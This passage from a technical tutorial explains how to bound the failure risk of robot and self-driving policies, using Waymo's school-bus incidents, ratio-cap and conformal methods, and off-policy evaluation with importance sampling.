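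This guarantee does not limit how many dangerous states the alarm misses, and even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. To limit misses, the operator needs examples of dangerous states. With 19 recorded crashes and a threshold at the lowest score among them, the chance that the alarm misses the next crash is at most one in 20, provided that the crash comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Policy A crashes in 0.02% of episodes, so collecting 19 crashes would take about 95,000 episodes. A safer robot would need even more, and the bound would not apply to a crash on a new ramp, which would come from a different distribution.

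Some dangerous states look exactly like safe ones. If wet and dry floors look the same in the robot's camera images, a detector that uses only those images will raise alarms at the same rate on both, for example 0.1% of the time. Training the detector better can't change this, but adding a moisture sensor could. A familiar state can also become dangerous because the policy has changed, and a detector that scores only the surroundings will miss that too.

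### What the fallback must guarantee

An alarm helps only if something safer happens next. The *fallback* is whatever takes over, such as an emergency stop, a simpler controller or a human who answers a question. From any state in which the alarm may go off, it has to bring the system to safety in the time that remains. (A filter that checks every action, alarm or no alarm, is a different design.)

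If the alarm goes off in a share a of episodes, the fallback fails in a share f of those, and a share m of all episodes fail without an alarm, the total failure rate is

m + a × f.

If an alarm occurs in a = 0.1% of episodes and the fallback fails in f = 5% of those, the fallback adds only 0.005% to the overall failure rate. But f needs its own evidence, and the alarm is designed to fire in states with few records. Certifying that f is at most 5% takes 59 responses without a failure. At one alarm per 1,000 episodes, that means about 59,000 episodes, so it is quicker to trigger alarms deliberately. If the environment changes so that every episode triggers an alarm, the same fallback adds 5%.

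A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how a change of this kind can overload a fallback. Waymo designs its self-driving cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a human to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service in the area.

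The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. A limit on false alarms per episode doesn't limit how many alarms arrive together, because a power cut affects many cars at once. If 1,000 robots each need three minutes of human attention, one person can easily handle the requests over a month, but ten people need five hours if they all arrive at once. Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent.

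Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the backlog, but it also changes the policy at those junctions, so the 7,000 crossings do not directly measure how the new version behaves there.

A system can also detect a hazard but respond too weakly. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA (2026) confirmed in a letter to Waymo that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

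### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and was adding about two million a week, according to the same document.

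Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo says that this behaviour appeared only with this release. On that account, the 100 million miles came from earlier policies, and even a perfect record with school buses over that distance would not have applied to the new one.

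The cars recognised the buses and slowed or stopped, so an alarm for unfamiliar surroundings would probably not have gone off. But the new release lacked a record of its own behaviour around stopped buses. US schools close for most of the summer, so test drives in the weeks before 20 August would have met few stopped school buses.

Averages over miles hide this kind of problem. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or about 1.5 million miles per citation. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company also said that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That can be true even if the cars handle stopped buses badly,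 because such buses make up a tiny part of all driving. A coverage audit would divide violations by the number of stopped buses encountered, but neither the recall report nor NHTSA's opening document gives that number. The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports 19 violations, or 1.5 a week. That would be a failure rate of 1% per encounter if the cars met 150 stopped buses a week there, or 10% if they met 15.

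Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Five of the 19 Austin violations happened after 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, the company and the district tried to collect the missing data. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that they spent four hours in a parking lot with two cars and seven buses of different makes. A district official said that two or three more violations followed. Even 100 encounters without a violation in that test would only have supported an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate per encounter, and only in a parking lot without ordinary traffic.

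On 12 January 2026 the fallback failed as well. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote worker to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the car stopped correctly and sent the right query, so the certified system has to include the remote workers.

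In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so the number of school buses Waymo's vehicles encountered without a violation matters more than the number of months.

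## Carrying a certificate to an updated policy by limiting the change

Waymo's school-bus violations began with a software release. An operator releasing an update would want to know the new policy's risk before deploying it. Several methods try to bound that risk by starting from the old policy's certificate, limiting how far the new policy may depart from the old one, and calculating how much the failure bound must increase.

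### From small changes in actions to large changes in states

Suppose the old and new policies choose differently in 1% of decisions. Then 63% of 100-decision episodes (1 − 0.99^100) contain at least one different choice, after which the agent may be in states the old policy would not have reached. A robot often returns to its usual path after a small detour, but a language model's transcript keeps every word. Once two transcripts differ by a word, they never reach the same state again, although most such differences are harmless.

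Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured this in language models during training. The only randomness in a model's response is its choice of tokens (words or parts of words). The new policy's chance of reaching a given state, divided by the old policy's, is therefore the product of the policy ratios of all earlier tokens. The ratios for single tokens stayed fairly stable along the response, while the ratios for states moved steadily further from 1. Even a ratio of 1.001 at every token of a response would multiply to about 55 after 4,000 tokens.

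### The performance-difference identity

An exact formula links the two failure rates. Let the advantage A_old(s,a) be the change in the chance of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then returns to the old policy, compared with following the old policy all along. (A high advantage is bad here.) Then

P_new(failure) − P_old(failure) = Σ (from t = 1 to T) average of A_old(s_t, a_t),

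where both the states and the actions come from the new policy. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof for discounted rewards, and the same idea works here. Follow the new policy through an episode and, at each state, write down the old policy's chance of failing from there. The list starts, on average, at the old failure rate and ends at 1 if the episode failed or 0 if it didn't. The changes along the list therefore add up to the difference between the two failure rates, and the average change at each step is the advantage.

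In the warehouse, policy A crashes in 0.02% of episodes. At the fork, the narrow corridor has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.0002 = 0.1998 and the wide one an advantage of −0.0001. Policy B takes the narrow corridor 30% of the time, so its crash rate is higher by

0.3 × 0.1998 − 0.7 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.06,

which gives the 6% calculated earlier.

The operator has records only from A's states. This doesn't matter at the fork, because both policies arrive there in the same way. But suppose B also drives faster inside the narrow corridor, which raises the crash rate there from 20% to 50%. B is in that corridor in 30% of episodes, so its overall crash rate is 15%. If the operator averages over A's states, they will give the extra danger a weight of 0.05% and still predict 6%.

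Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the old policy's states anyway and add a penalty for doing so:

J(new) − J(old) ≤ 1/(1−γ) × average of [A_old(s,a) + 2γM/(1−γ) × D(s)].

J is the expected total cost of a run, with costs discounted by a factor γ per step, and A_old now measures cost. D(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s, or half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Both terms in the brackets are averages over the old policy's states, and the first uses the new policy's actions. M is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. It is harder to obtain from old records because it covers states the old policy never visited. In the faster-driving example, M is 0.3 because of a corridor that appears about once in A's records.

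The penalty is also large. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier 2γ/(1−γ)² is 19,800. If the policies differ in 1% of choices on average and M is 0.001, the penalty is 0.2, or 20 percentage points when a crash has a cost of 1. Achiam and colleagues expected an update with this penalty to take very small steps, so their practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence between the policies. This limit also gives a worst-case guarantee, but with a divergence limit of 0.01 and the same γ and M, the cost may exceed its target by 1.4, more than one crash per episode. The method is useful for training agents, where rough guidance is enough.

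Language-model training usually has no discounting, so 1/(1−γ) would be infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version for responses of finite length, in which the length T plays a similar role. Such bounds become loose for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the classical bound on the error from using the old policy's states is 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The paper's best refinement lowers the bound to 4.1, which is still too large to be useful because the reward is at most 1.

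That refinement assumes that the total variation between the policies' complete responses is only 5%. Someone who knew this could bound the failure rate much more simply, because by the definition of total variation no event can become more than 5 percentage points more likely, but establishing the 5% is hard. Li and colleagues prove that a small average divergence puts no limit on the largest one. In their example, the policies differ strongly in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. As p shrinks, so does the average divergence, but the divergence in that context stays the same. The narrow corridor is such a context when we compare B with A on A's records.

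### Capping the policy ratio

Cloete and colleagues limit the policy ratio in every state. In their method, SPoRt, the new policy may never give an action more than c times the probability that the old one gave it. The new failure bound then follows from the probability of a single episode. Both policies face the same starting conditions and the same environment, so those factors cancel when one divides the new policy's probability for an episode by the old one's. Only the T policy ratios remain:

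P_new(episode) / P_old(episode) ≤ c^T.

This holds for every episode, so it holds for the sum over all episodes that contain a failure:

P_new(failure) ≤ c^T × P_old(failure) ≤ ε·c^T.

The new bound holds whenever the old one does, so the confidence stays the same. The bound doesn't require knowing which states are dangerous. The paper's proof covers continuous states and allows a different cap at each step, with the product of the caps replacing c^T.

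The table starts from a certified limit of 0.1%.

| Decisions per episode | New bound if c = 1.1 | Largest c that keeps the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10 |
| 20 | 0.67% | 1.12 |
| 100 | none (the formula exceeds 100%) | 1.023 |
| 4,096 | none | 1.0006 |

Policies A and B differ at one decision only, so every other cap is 1. At the fork, B takes the narrow corridor 600 times as often as A (30% against 0.05%), so A's certified limit of 0.1% becomes a bound of 60% for B, whose true crash rate is 6%. The bound is ten times too high, mostly because A's certified limit is five times its true crash rate. The remaining factor of two arises because the bound multiplies all of A's crashes by 600, although half of them happen in the wide corridor, which B uses less than A does. Total variation gives a lower bound in this case. It is about 30% at the fork, so B's crash rate can be at most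 about 0.1% + 30%. Both bounds are valid, so the operator can use the lower one. The ratio cap is usually better when the change is small and failures are rare, because it stops the new policy from concentrating the changed probability on dangerous actions.

The cap becomes very loose over many steps. The new policy's action probabilities add up to 1, but the upper limits on them add up to c. Cloete and colleagues describe the excess as artificial probability mass, and the bound adds more of it at every step.

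An engineer can impose the cap on a policy that doesn't respect it. At each step, SPoRt takes milliseconds to solve a small optimisation problem that finds the permitted policy closest to the one the engineer wants. If the policies draw each action from a bell curve, the permitted curve has to be narrower than the old one, and its centre can move only a little. By the paper's formula, a cap of 1.1 lets the centre for a single control, such as steering, move by at most 9% of the old curve's standard deviation. A more random old policy therefore leaves more room for change. If the old policy always picks the same action, any different choice has an infinite ratio, so no finite cap allows it.

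Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on the robot described earlier, whose certificate was 0.9% over at most 21 decisions, aiming to make it reach its goal faster. The advance bound rises to about 10% at c = 1.12 and reaches 100% at around c = 1.25. Over the same range, upper limits calculated from 1,000 test runs at each setting stayed near 2.5%. These limits exceed 0.9% even for the unchanged policy because they come from a tenth as many runs as the certificate. At c = 1.12, where the bound is about ten times the original, successful runs were only 2% shorter.

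Much larger changes were safe if the robot trained under the cap. With c = 100, its measured limit was still about 2.5%. A policy trained to drive straight at the goal and capped only after training violated the requirement far more often with the same c, and its average path ran through the hazard. The formula gives both policies the same bound because they have the same ratio cap.

The cap also has to hold for the policy as deployed. Li and colleagues point out that training and serving software can compute different probabilities from the same weights. Some language models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones are used. In their illustration, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, so the probabilities differ by a factor of 900 without any retraining.

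### Adding a margin for the update

Some certificates bound a prediction error, and a planner then keeps a safety distance of that size. The usual way to obtain the bound is *split conformal prediction*. The engineer sets aside n runs that played no part in building the predictor and gives each a score, such as the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, the bound is the one in position

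k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 runs and ε = 10%, that is the 901st. A new run's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most ε. The argument works for any predictor, good or bad. It requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the others.

A car that uses this bound changes the distribution by using it. If it gives pedestrians more room, they walk differently, and the measured error no longer applies. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by adding a margin:

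new radius = measured quantile + sensitivity × size of the change in the plan.

The quantile is the conformal bound from runs of the current policy. The size of the change is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any time step. The sensitivity β bounds how far the pedestrian's path moves at any moment when the plan changes by one unit and the random influences stay the same. Each run's score can then rise by at most the margin, so a score that was below the quantile stays below the quantile plus the margin.

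Such a β exists only if the motion of both the car and the pedestrian is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in their positions or in the controls changes the next position by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If each step can enlarge a difference by 5%, the difference can grow to more than 11 times its original size over 50 steps. A pedestrian who turns back as soon as the car comes within two metres breaks the assumption, because moving the car by a centimetre can change which way they walk. The method also needs a first radius already known to be safe.

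There is a circularity left, since the new plan depends on the new radius and the radius depends on the plan. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A cheaper one assumes that the planner is Lipschitz too, so that a change in the radius changes the plan by at most a fixed multiple. Multiplying this constant by β gives a gain κ, and for κ below 1 the rule is:

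- if the measured quantile q is at most the current radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ);
- if q is larger than r, the new radius is (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

A planner that may switch from passing on the left to passing on the right has no such constant, and neither does a robot choosing between two corridors.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignores this reaction. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning the pedestrian stays within the radius around the predicted path in 90% of runs, and recalibrated the radius on 1,000 runs per round. With the margin, coverage stayed on target while the radius shrank and settled at about 0.78. When they recalibrated every round without a margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered later. A fixed radius calibrated once without interaction was smaller,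 at 0.54, but its coverage also collapsed.

The second test put one quadcopter among five others. The first radius was 8 metres, the measured quantile was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the radius was about 1 metre, and the quadcopter flew straighter and earned more reward. The paper's proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third, so it doesn't cover this test. The test also gives no evidence that the margin prevents collisions, because no collisions occurred with any method. The other quadcopters had trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

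The second test computes a separate quantile for each of the five aircraft and uses the largest. This gives each aircraft 90% coverage, but the five 10% allowances could add up, so that at least one aircraft leaves its region in as many as 50% of runs. Measured coverage did stay above 90%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each mission a single score for each type of robot. The score can be the worst error in the group or, if the mission can tolerate one robot with a larger error, the second worst. Robots may influence one another within a mission as long as the missions are independent. Each type has its own margin, which allows for updates to the other types as well.

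Cherenson and Panagou also choose the quantile in a way that needs fewer calibration runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues lower ε by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) so that their bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration runs actually collected. For a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, that correction alone would require about 1.5 million runs per round. Cherenson and Panagou's exact binomial rule requires 2,995, the same number as the zero-failure rule.

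Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the margin to feedback controllers in a 2026 follow-up, which is also the source of the earlier example of a controller with its direction backwards. A feedback controller chooses each control from the current state, so updating it changes the states, which change the controls again. The sensitivity has to account for this whole loop. The score is now the mathematical model's largest error along a run, so the bound needs to cover only the states that runs pass through, which is much easier than bounding the model's error everywhere. The starting state is the only source of randomness in this version.

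### Recalibrating until nothing moves

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses repeated calibration instead of a margin. The method runs the agent, calibrates a safety distance, deploys the agent with that distance, collects new runs in which the other agents have reacted, and calibrates again until the distance stops changing. It converges if the product of two constants is less than 1. One limits how much a shift in behaviour can change the calibrated distance, and the other limits how much a change in the distance can shift behaviour. If the product is 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining discrepancy, so seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial discrepancy. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods.

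The first constant can be very large. Suppose the prediction error is zero in 90.1% of runs and one metre in the rest, so its 90% quantile is zero. If the error becomes one metre in another 0.2% of runs, the quantile jumps to one metre, although the average error rises by only two millimetres. Safety work often involves rare, severe errors, so an engineer can't assume convergence.

The guarantee also applies only to the behaviour at the end of the process. The agent may be unsafe before that, as the car was in the early rounds without a margin, but this does no harm in a simulator. The engineer can then freeze the last policy and test it on new runs. The resulting certificate is valid even if the process had not fully converged.

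### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the data determine how large the policy ratio may be. Their setting is a task with one action per case, such as answering a question or proposing a molecule. They start with a safe policy and a new one that performs better but may be unsafe, and blend them by giving each action a probability proportional to

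min(new probability, c × safe probability).

A very small c reproduces the safe policy, and a very large c reproduces the new one. After rescaling, the actual ratio can be somewhat above c. For each c, the method reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the blend's failure rate, then adds an allowance for the possibility that the next case is a failure with the largest possible weight. It starts with the smallest c and increases it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Picking the largest c that looked safe would instead favour lucky estimates, as picking the best of 20 candidates does.

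The choice between two corridors is a single decision, so the method applies. Suppose A completed all 3,000 episodes without a crash, including one trip through the narrow corridor, and the operator will accept a 1% crash rate. The allowance for the next case then permits a ratio of about 30. The blended policy takes the narrow corridor in 1.5% of episodes and crashes in about 0.3%. SPoRt would permit a ratio of 10, because it multiplies the certified 0.1%.

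That extra freedom weakens the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets and cases, with no separate confidence level. The expected failure rate may exceed the tolerance by an amount that depends on how much the chosen c would change if one record were different. If c typically changes by 1%, a tolerance of 5% becomes about 6%. The guarantee also requires that the safe policy actually meets the tolerance and that the mix of cases stays the same. In practice, Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights.

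The experiments used much higher tolerances than a robot operator would accept. In one, a small language model designed sequences that stand in for biological molecules, and over 80% of its proposals were infeasible without control. The method kept the infeasible rate near each chosen target, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best designs because the model used fewer trials on infeasible sequences. On three data-selection tasks, the method kept violations to a 20% target. A tolerance of 0.1% with a ratio of 10 would require about 10,000 records for the allowance alone.

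### When to run the new policy instead

If the new policy can run in a faithful simulator or on a closed floor, new runs are nearly always the better choice. 2,995 episodes without a failure support a 0.1% limit, however much the policy has changed. With only 1,000 runs, Cloete and colleagues obtained a limit of 2.5%, compared with their advance bound of 10%. New runs also make sense when a vendor doesn't disclose action probabilities, because nobody can then check a ratio cap.

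SPoRt is useful when the first runs could hurt someone and episodes contain few decisions. With 20 decisions and a cap of 1.1, the warehouse operator knows beforehand that 2,995 test episodes will include at most about 20 crashes on average. The operator can decide whether the building and the robot can withstand that many, then run the tests and replace the advance bound with one measured from the results. For long episodes, the cap has to be so close to 1 that there is little reason to update the policy. Reweighting old records can give a tighter estimate if they contain enough of the actions that the new policy prefers.

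The margin method suits robots that work among people, where a simulator may reproduce people's reactions badly and every round of data collection has to be safe. It still needs new runs after each update, and the error probabilities of successive rounds add up. Conformal policy control can set a limit before the new policy acts, so it is attractive for single-answer tasks with plenty of old records and a tolerance of several percent.

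## Estimating an updated policy's risk from old records

A ratio cap assumes that the new policy makes every kind of failure more likely by the full amount allowed. An operator who has kept the old episodes can instead calculate how much more or less likely the new policy makes each one. This is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates one policy's performance from another policy's records. It is useful when trying out the new policy would be dangerous, as in helicopter flight or medical treatment (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014, *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*).

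### Weighting each old episode

The new policy's failure rate is the sum of P_new(episode) over all episodes that contain a failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_old(episode) turns the sum into an average over the old policy's episodes:

P_new(failure) = average over old episodes of w × f,

w = product over all steps t of π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

Here f is 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it didn't. The weight w contains only policy ratios, because the terms for the starting conditions and the environment cancel, as they did for the ratio cap. In this method, called *importance sampling*, the operator adds up the weights of the failed episodes and divides by the total number of episodes, N. Over many sets of records, the estimates average out to the true value if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take, a condition called *support*.

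Policies A and B differ only at the fork. A recorded trip through the narrow corridor gets a weight of 600 (0.3/0.0005), and one through the wide corridor gets 0.70 (0.7/0.9995). A single crash in the narrow corridor therefore adds 600/3,000, or 20 percentage points, to the estimate.

| What A's 3,000 episodes contain | Probability | Estimated crash rate for B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
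| No trip through the narrow corridor | 22% | about 0% | 3,000 |
| At least one trip there, no crash | 52% | about 0% | mostly 14 to 20 |
| One crash there | 22% | about 20% | mostly 14 to 20 |
| Two or more crashes there | 4% | 40% or more | mostly 14 to 20 |

B crashes in 6% of episodes, and no row gives an estimate close to that. There is a 74% chance that the records contain no narrow-corridor crash, in which case the estimate is far too low. The method is right on average only because occasional large overestimates offset the frequent underestimates.

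The last column is (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. It equals N if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses it to detect unstable updates when training language models on old data. The operator can estimate it before collecting any records by dividing N by the average of w². Here that average is 0.0005 × 600² + 0.9995 × 0.70² ≈ 180, so 3,000 episodes are about as informative as 17 equally weighted ones.

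The effective sample size of 3,000 in the first row is misleading. If no episode enters the narrow corridor, every weight is 0.70, and equal weights give the maximum effective sample size even though the evidence about B is at its weakest. The average weight shows the problem. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.70 because the records contain none of the behaviour that makes up 30% of B's episodes.

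For a standard error of one percentage point, the operator would need about 360,000 episodes of A. Running B itself would take about 565.

### Long episodes

Weights multiply from step to step, and the average of w² does too if each step contributes the same factor regardless of what happened before. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at every step, and the new one picks the first action 65.8% of the time. The average of w² then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Over 50 steps it reaches 1.1^50 ≈ 117, so 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 85. Over 100 steps, their effective sample size is less than one.

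*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 for episodes of 4 steps to 5.8 billion for 64 steps. When estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32, though the true variance can't be. Most of the variance comes from episodes with enormous weights, which are so rare that the simulation never produced any.

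A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the variant's variance still generally grows exponentially with episode length.

### Bounds with a stated confidence

A certificate needs a bound as well as an estimate. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use a normal approximation instead. That would be unsafe in the warehouse, because A's records contain no crash 55% of the time, and the approximation would then give a margin of error of zero.

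Strict bounds are pessimistic because most of them allow for the largest weight that could occur. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested several on 100,000 episodes of a 20-step task in which a car must climb out of a valley. They scaled the car's performance to between 0 and 1. The largest weighted result in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The weighted results averaged 0.191, but a standard inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million.

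Their remedy is to replace every weighted result above a threshold h with h. Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the new average is also a lower limit on the original. With Y for the trimmed results and V for their sample variance, the limit is

average of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) − 7h ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

It came to 0.154 on the car data. The threshold must not depend on the results used in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a separate 5% of the data.

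Because this is a lower limit, the operator should apply it to the success rate and subtract the result from 100% to get an upper limit on the crash rate. Trimming and missing support both make the estimated success rate too low, which overstates the crash risk. If the operator weighted the failures instead, they would make the policy look safer than it is. With a threshold of 1, A's 3,000 clean episodes show that B succeeds at least 69.7% of the time, so it crashes in at most about 30% of episodes. In effect, the method counts every trip B makes through the narrow corridor as a crash. With a threshold of 600, about 900,000 episodes of A would typically lower the limit on B's crash rate to 10%, which about 200 runs of B would also achieve.

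Thomas and colleagues also evaluated a new policy for choosing advertisements, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. They needed 2 million episodes of 20 decisions each to show that the new policy was better than the old one. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many episodes in a week or two, but few robot operators could.

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives a simpler bound, in which the margin of error for a failure rate is

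√((1 − δ)/(δ × n)),

where n is the expected effective sample size. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires n = 190,000, and with n = 17 the margin exceeds 100%. The formula needs the true average of w², not one estimated from the sampled weights. For continuous controls drawn from a bell curve, that average is infinite if the new curve's variance is twice the old one's or more.

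Narrower intervals require further assumptions. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) assumes that similar states and actions lead to similar outcomes. Its lower limits became much tighter as data accumulated, while those of Thomas and colleagues stayed near zero on the same small data sets. But the assumption can fail near a hazard. A robot two centimetres from the edge of a loading dock is in a very similar state to one that is just going over it, yet only the second is certain to fall.

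### Combining the records with predictions

Often the operator also has a simulator or a trained network that predicts failures. Let q(s,a) be its predicted chance of failure after action a in state s, and v(s) the average of q(s,a) over the new policy's actions. The *doubly robust* estimator starts at the end of each recorded episode, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and works backwards:

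estimate at step t = v(s_t) + ratio_t × (estimate at step t+1 − q(s_t, a_t)).

The doubly robust estimator uses the prediction as a baseline and weights only the prediction's errors. Good predictions have small errors, so large weights do less damage, and the weighted errors still correct bad predictions on average. When the old policy's probabilities are also unknown, the analyst estimates them too. The estimator is called doubly robust because the result is then right in the long run if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities are right.

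Jiang and Li tested this on 100-step episodes of the car task, with 5,000 episodes for evaluation. When they divided the data well between fitting the predictions and correcting them, the estimator was more accurate than importance sampling on all the data, for all four policies they tried. The records used for the correction must not have been used to fit the predictions or to train the new policy. The second requirement is easy to forget because a team tends to train its next policy on whatever data it has.

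The gain is small in the warehouse. Suppose a simulator predicts a 15% crash rate in the narrow corridor instead of the true 20%, but is right about the wide one, so it predicts that B crashes in 4.5% of episodes. If A's records contain no narrow-corridor trips, the estimate stays at 4.5%, however wrong the simulator is. A single narrow-corridor trip lowers the estimate by 3 points if it is safe and raises it by 17 if it ends in a crash. Even perfect predictions would only reduce the number of episodes needed for a one-point standard error from 360,000 to 288,000, because most of the variation comes from whether the robot happens to crash on its few narrow-corridor trips. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can reach that precision with fewer episodes without further knowledge of the environment.

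### Weighting states instead of whole episodes

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes an environment with one state and two actions. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the first action. Over 20 steps, about one old episode in a million matches the new policy at every step, and importance sampling gives the rest a weight of zero. Yet a few hundred steps would be enough to learn what each action does, because every step starts from the same state.

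Liu and colleagues exploit this by weighting single steps. Each recorded step gets the weight

[d_new(s)/d_old(s)] × [π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)],

where d is the state distribution. No product over time appears, so the weights need not grow with the length of the episode. The first ratio is unknown, but it has to satisfy a balance condition. If the analyst reweights all the recorded steps that lead into a state, their average weight must equal the state ratio of that state. The method fits a function for the ratio while a second function searches for states where the balance fails.

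The method works only if the old policy visits every state that the new one visits and the second function is flexible enough to find the imbalances. The recorded state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. For example, if a failure means exceeding a safety budget over the whole episode, the state must include how much of the budget has already been used. For a language-model agent, the state ratio is the product of all earlier policy ratios, so the original problem returns. The warehouse has only one relevant decision, so the narrow corridor still has a ratio of 600.

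### Fitting the failure chance directly

*Fitted value estimation* trains a network to predict the new policy's chance of failure from each state and action, without using ratios. For each recorded step, the training target is 1 if the step ended in failure, and otherwise the network's prediction for the next state, averaged over the new policy's actions. After each round of training, the analyst recalculates the targets and trains again.

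This can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the records contain two states equally often. The first always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and neither leads to a failure. The predictor has one adjustable number θ and predicts θ for the first state and 2θ for the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. If the method discounts later failures by 0.99 per step, each round multiplies θ by 1.188. A starting error of 0.001 grows to 5.5 after 50 rounds, although no probability can exceed 1. An agent in this environment would spend nearly all its time in the second state, and the error would shrink if the records contained the two states in those proportions.

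Jiang and Xie explain that the predictor must be able to represent the targets of every round as well as the final answer. A bigger network does not reliably solve this, because the more predictions it can represent, the more targets it has to match. The analyst can't easily tell from the data whether the predictor meets this condition.

### What no estimator can recover

One might hope that a cleverer method would avoid all these difficulties. Li, Munos and Szepesvári show why it can't. Imagine two warehouses that differ only in the narrow corridor, which is perfectly safe in one and always fatal in the other. B crashes in about 0% of episodes in the first and 30% in the second. If A's records contain no trip through the corridor, they look the same in both warehouses, so any estimate is wrong by at least 15 points in one of them. This happens in 22% of data sets, which gives a typical (root-mean-square)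 error of at least

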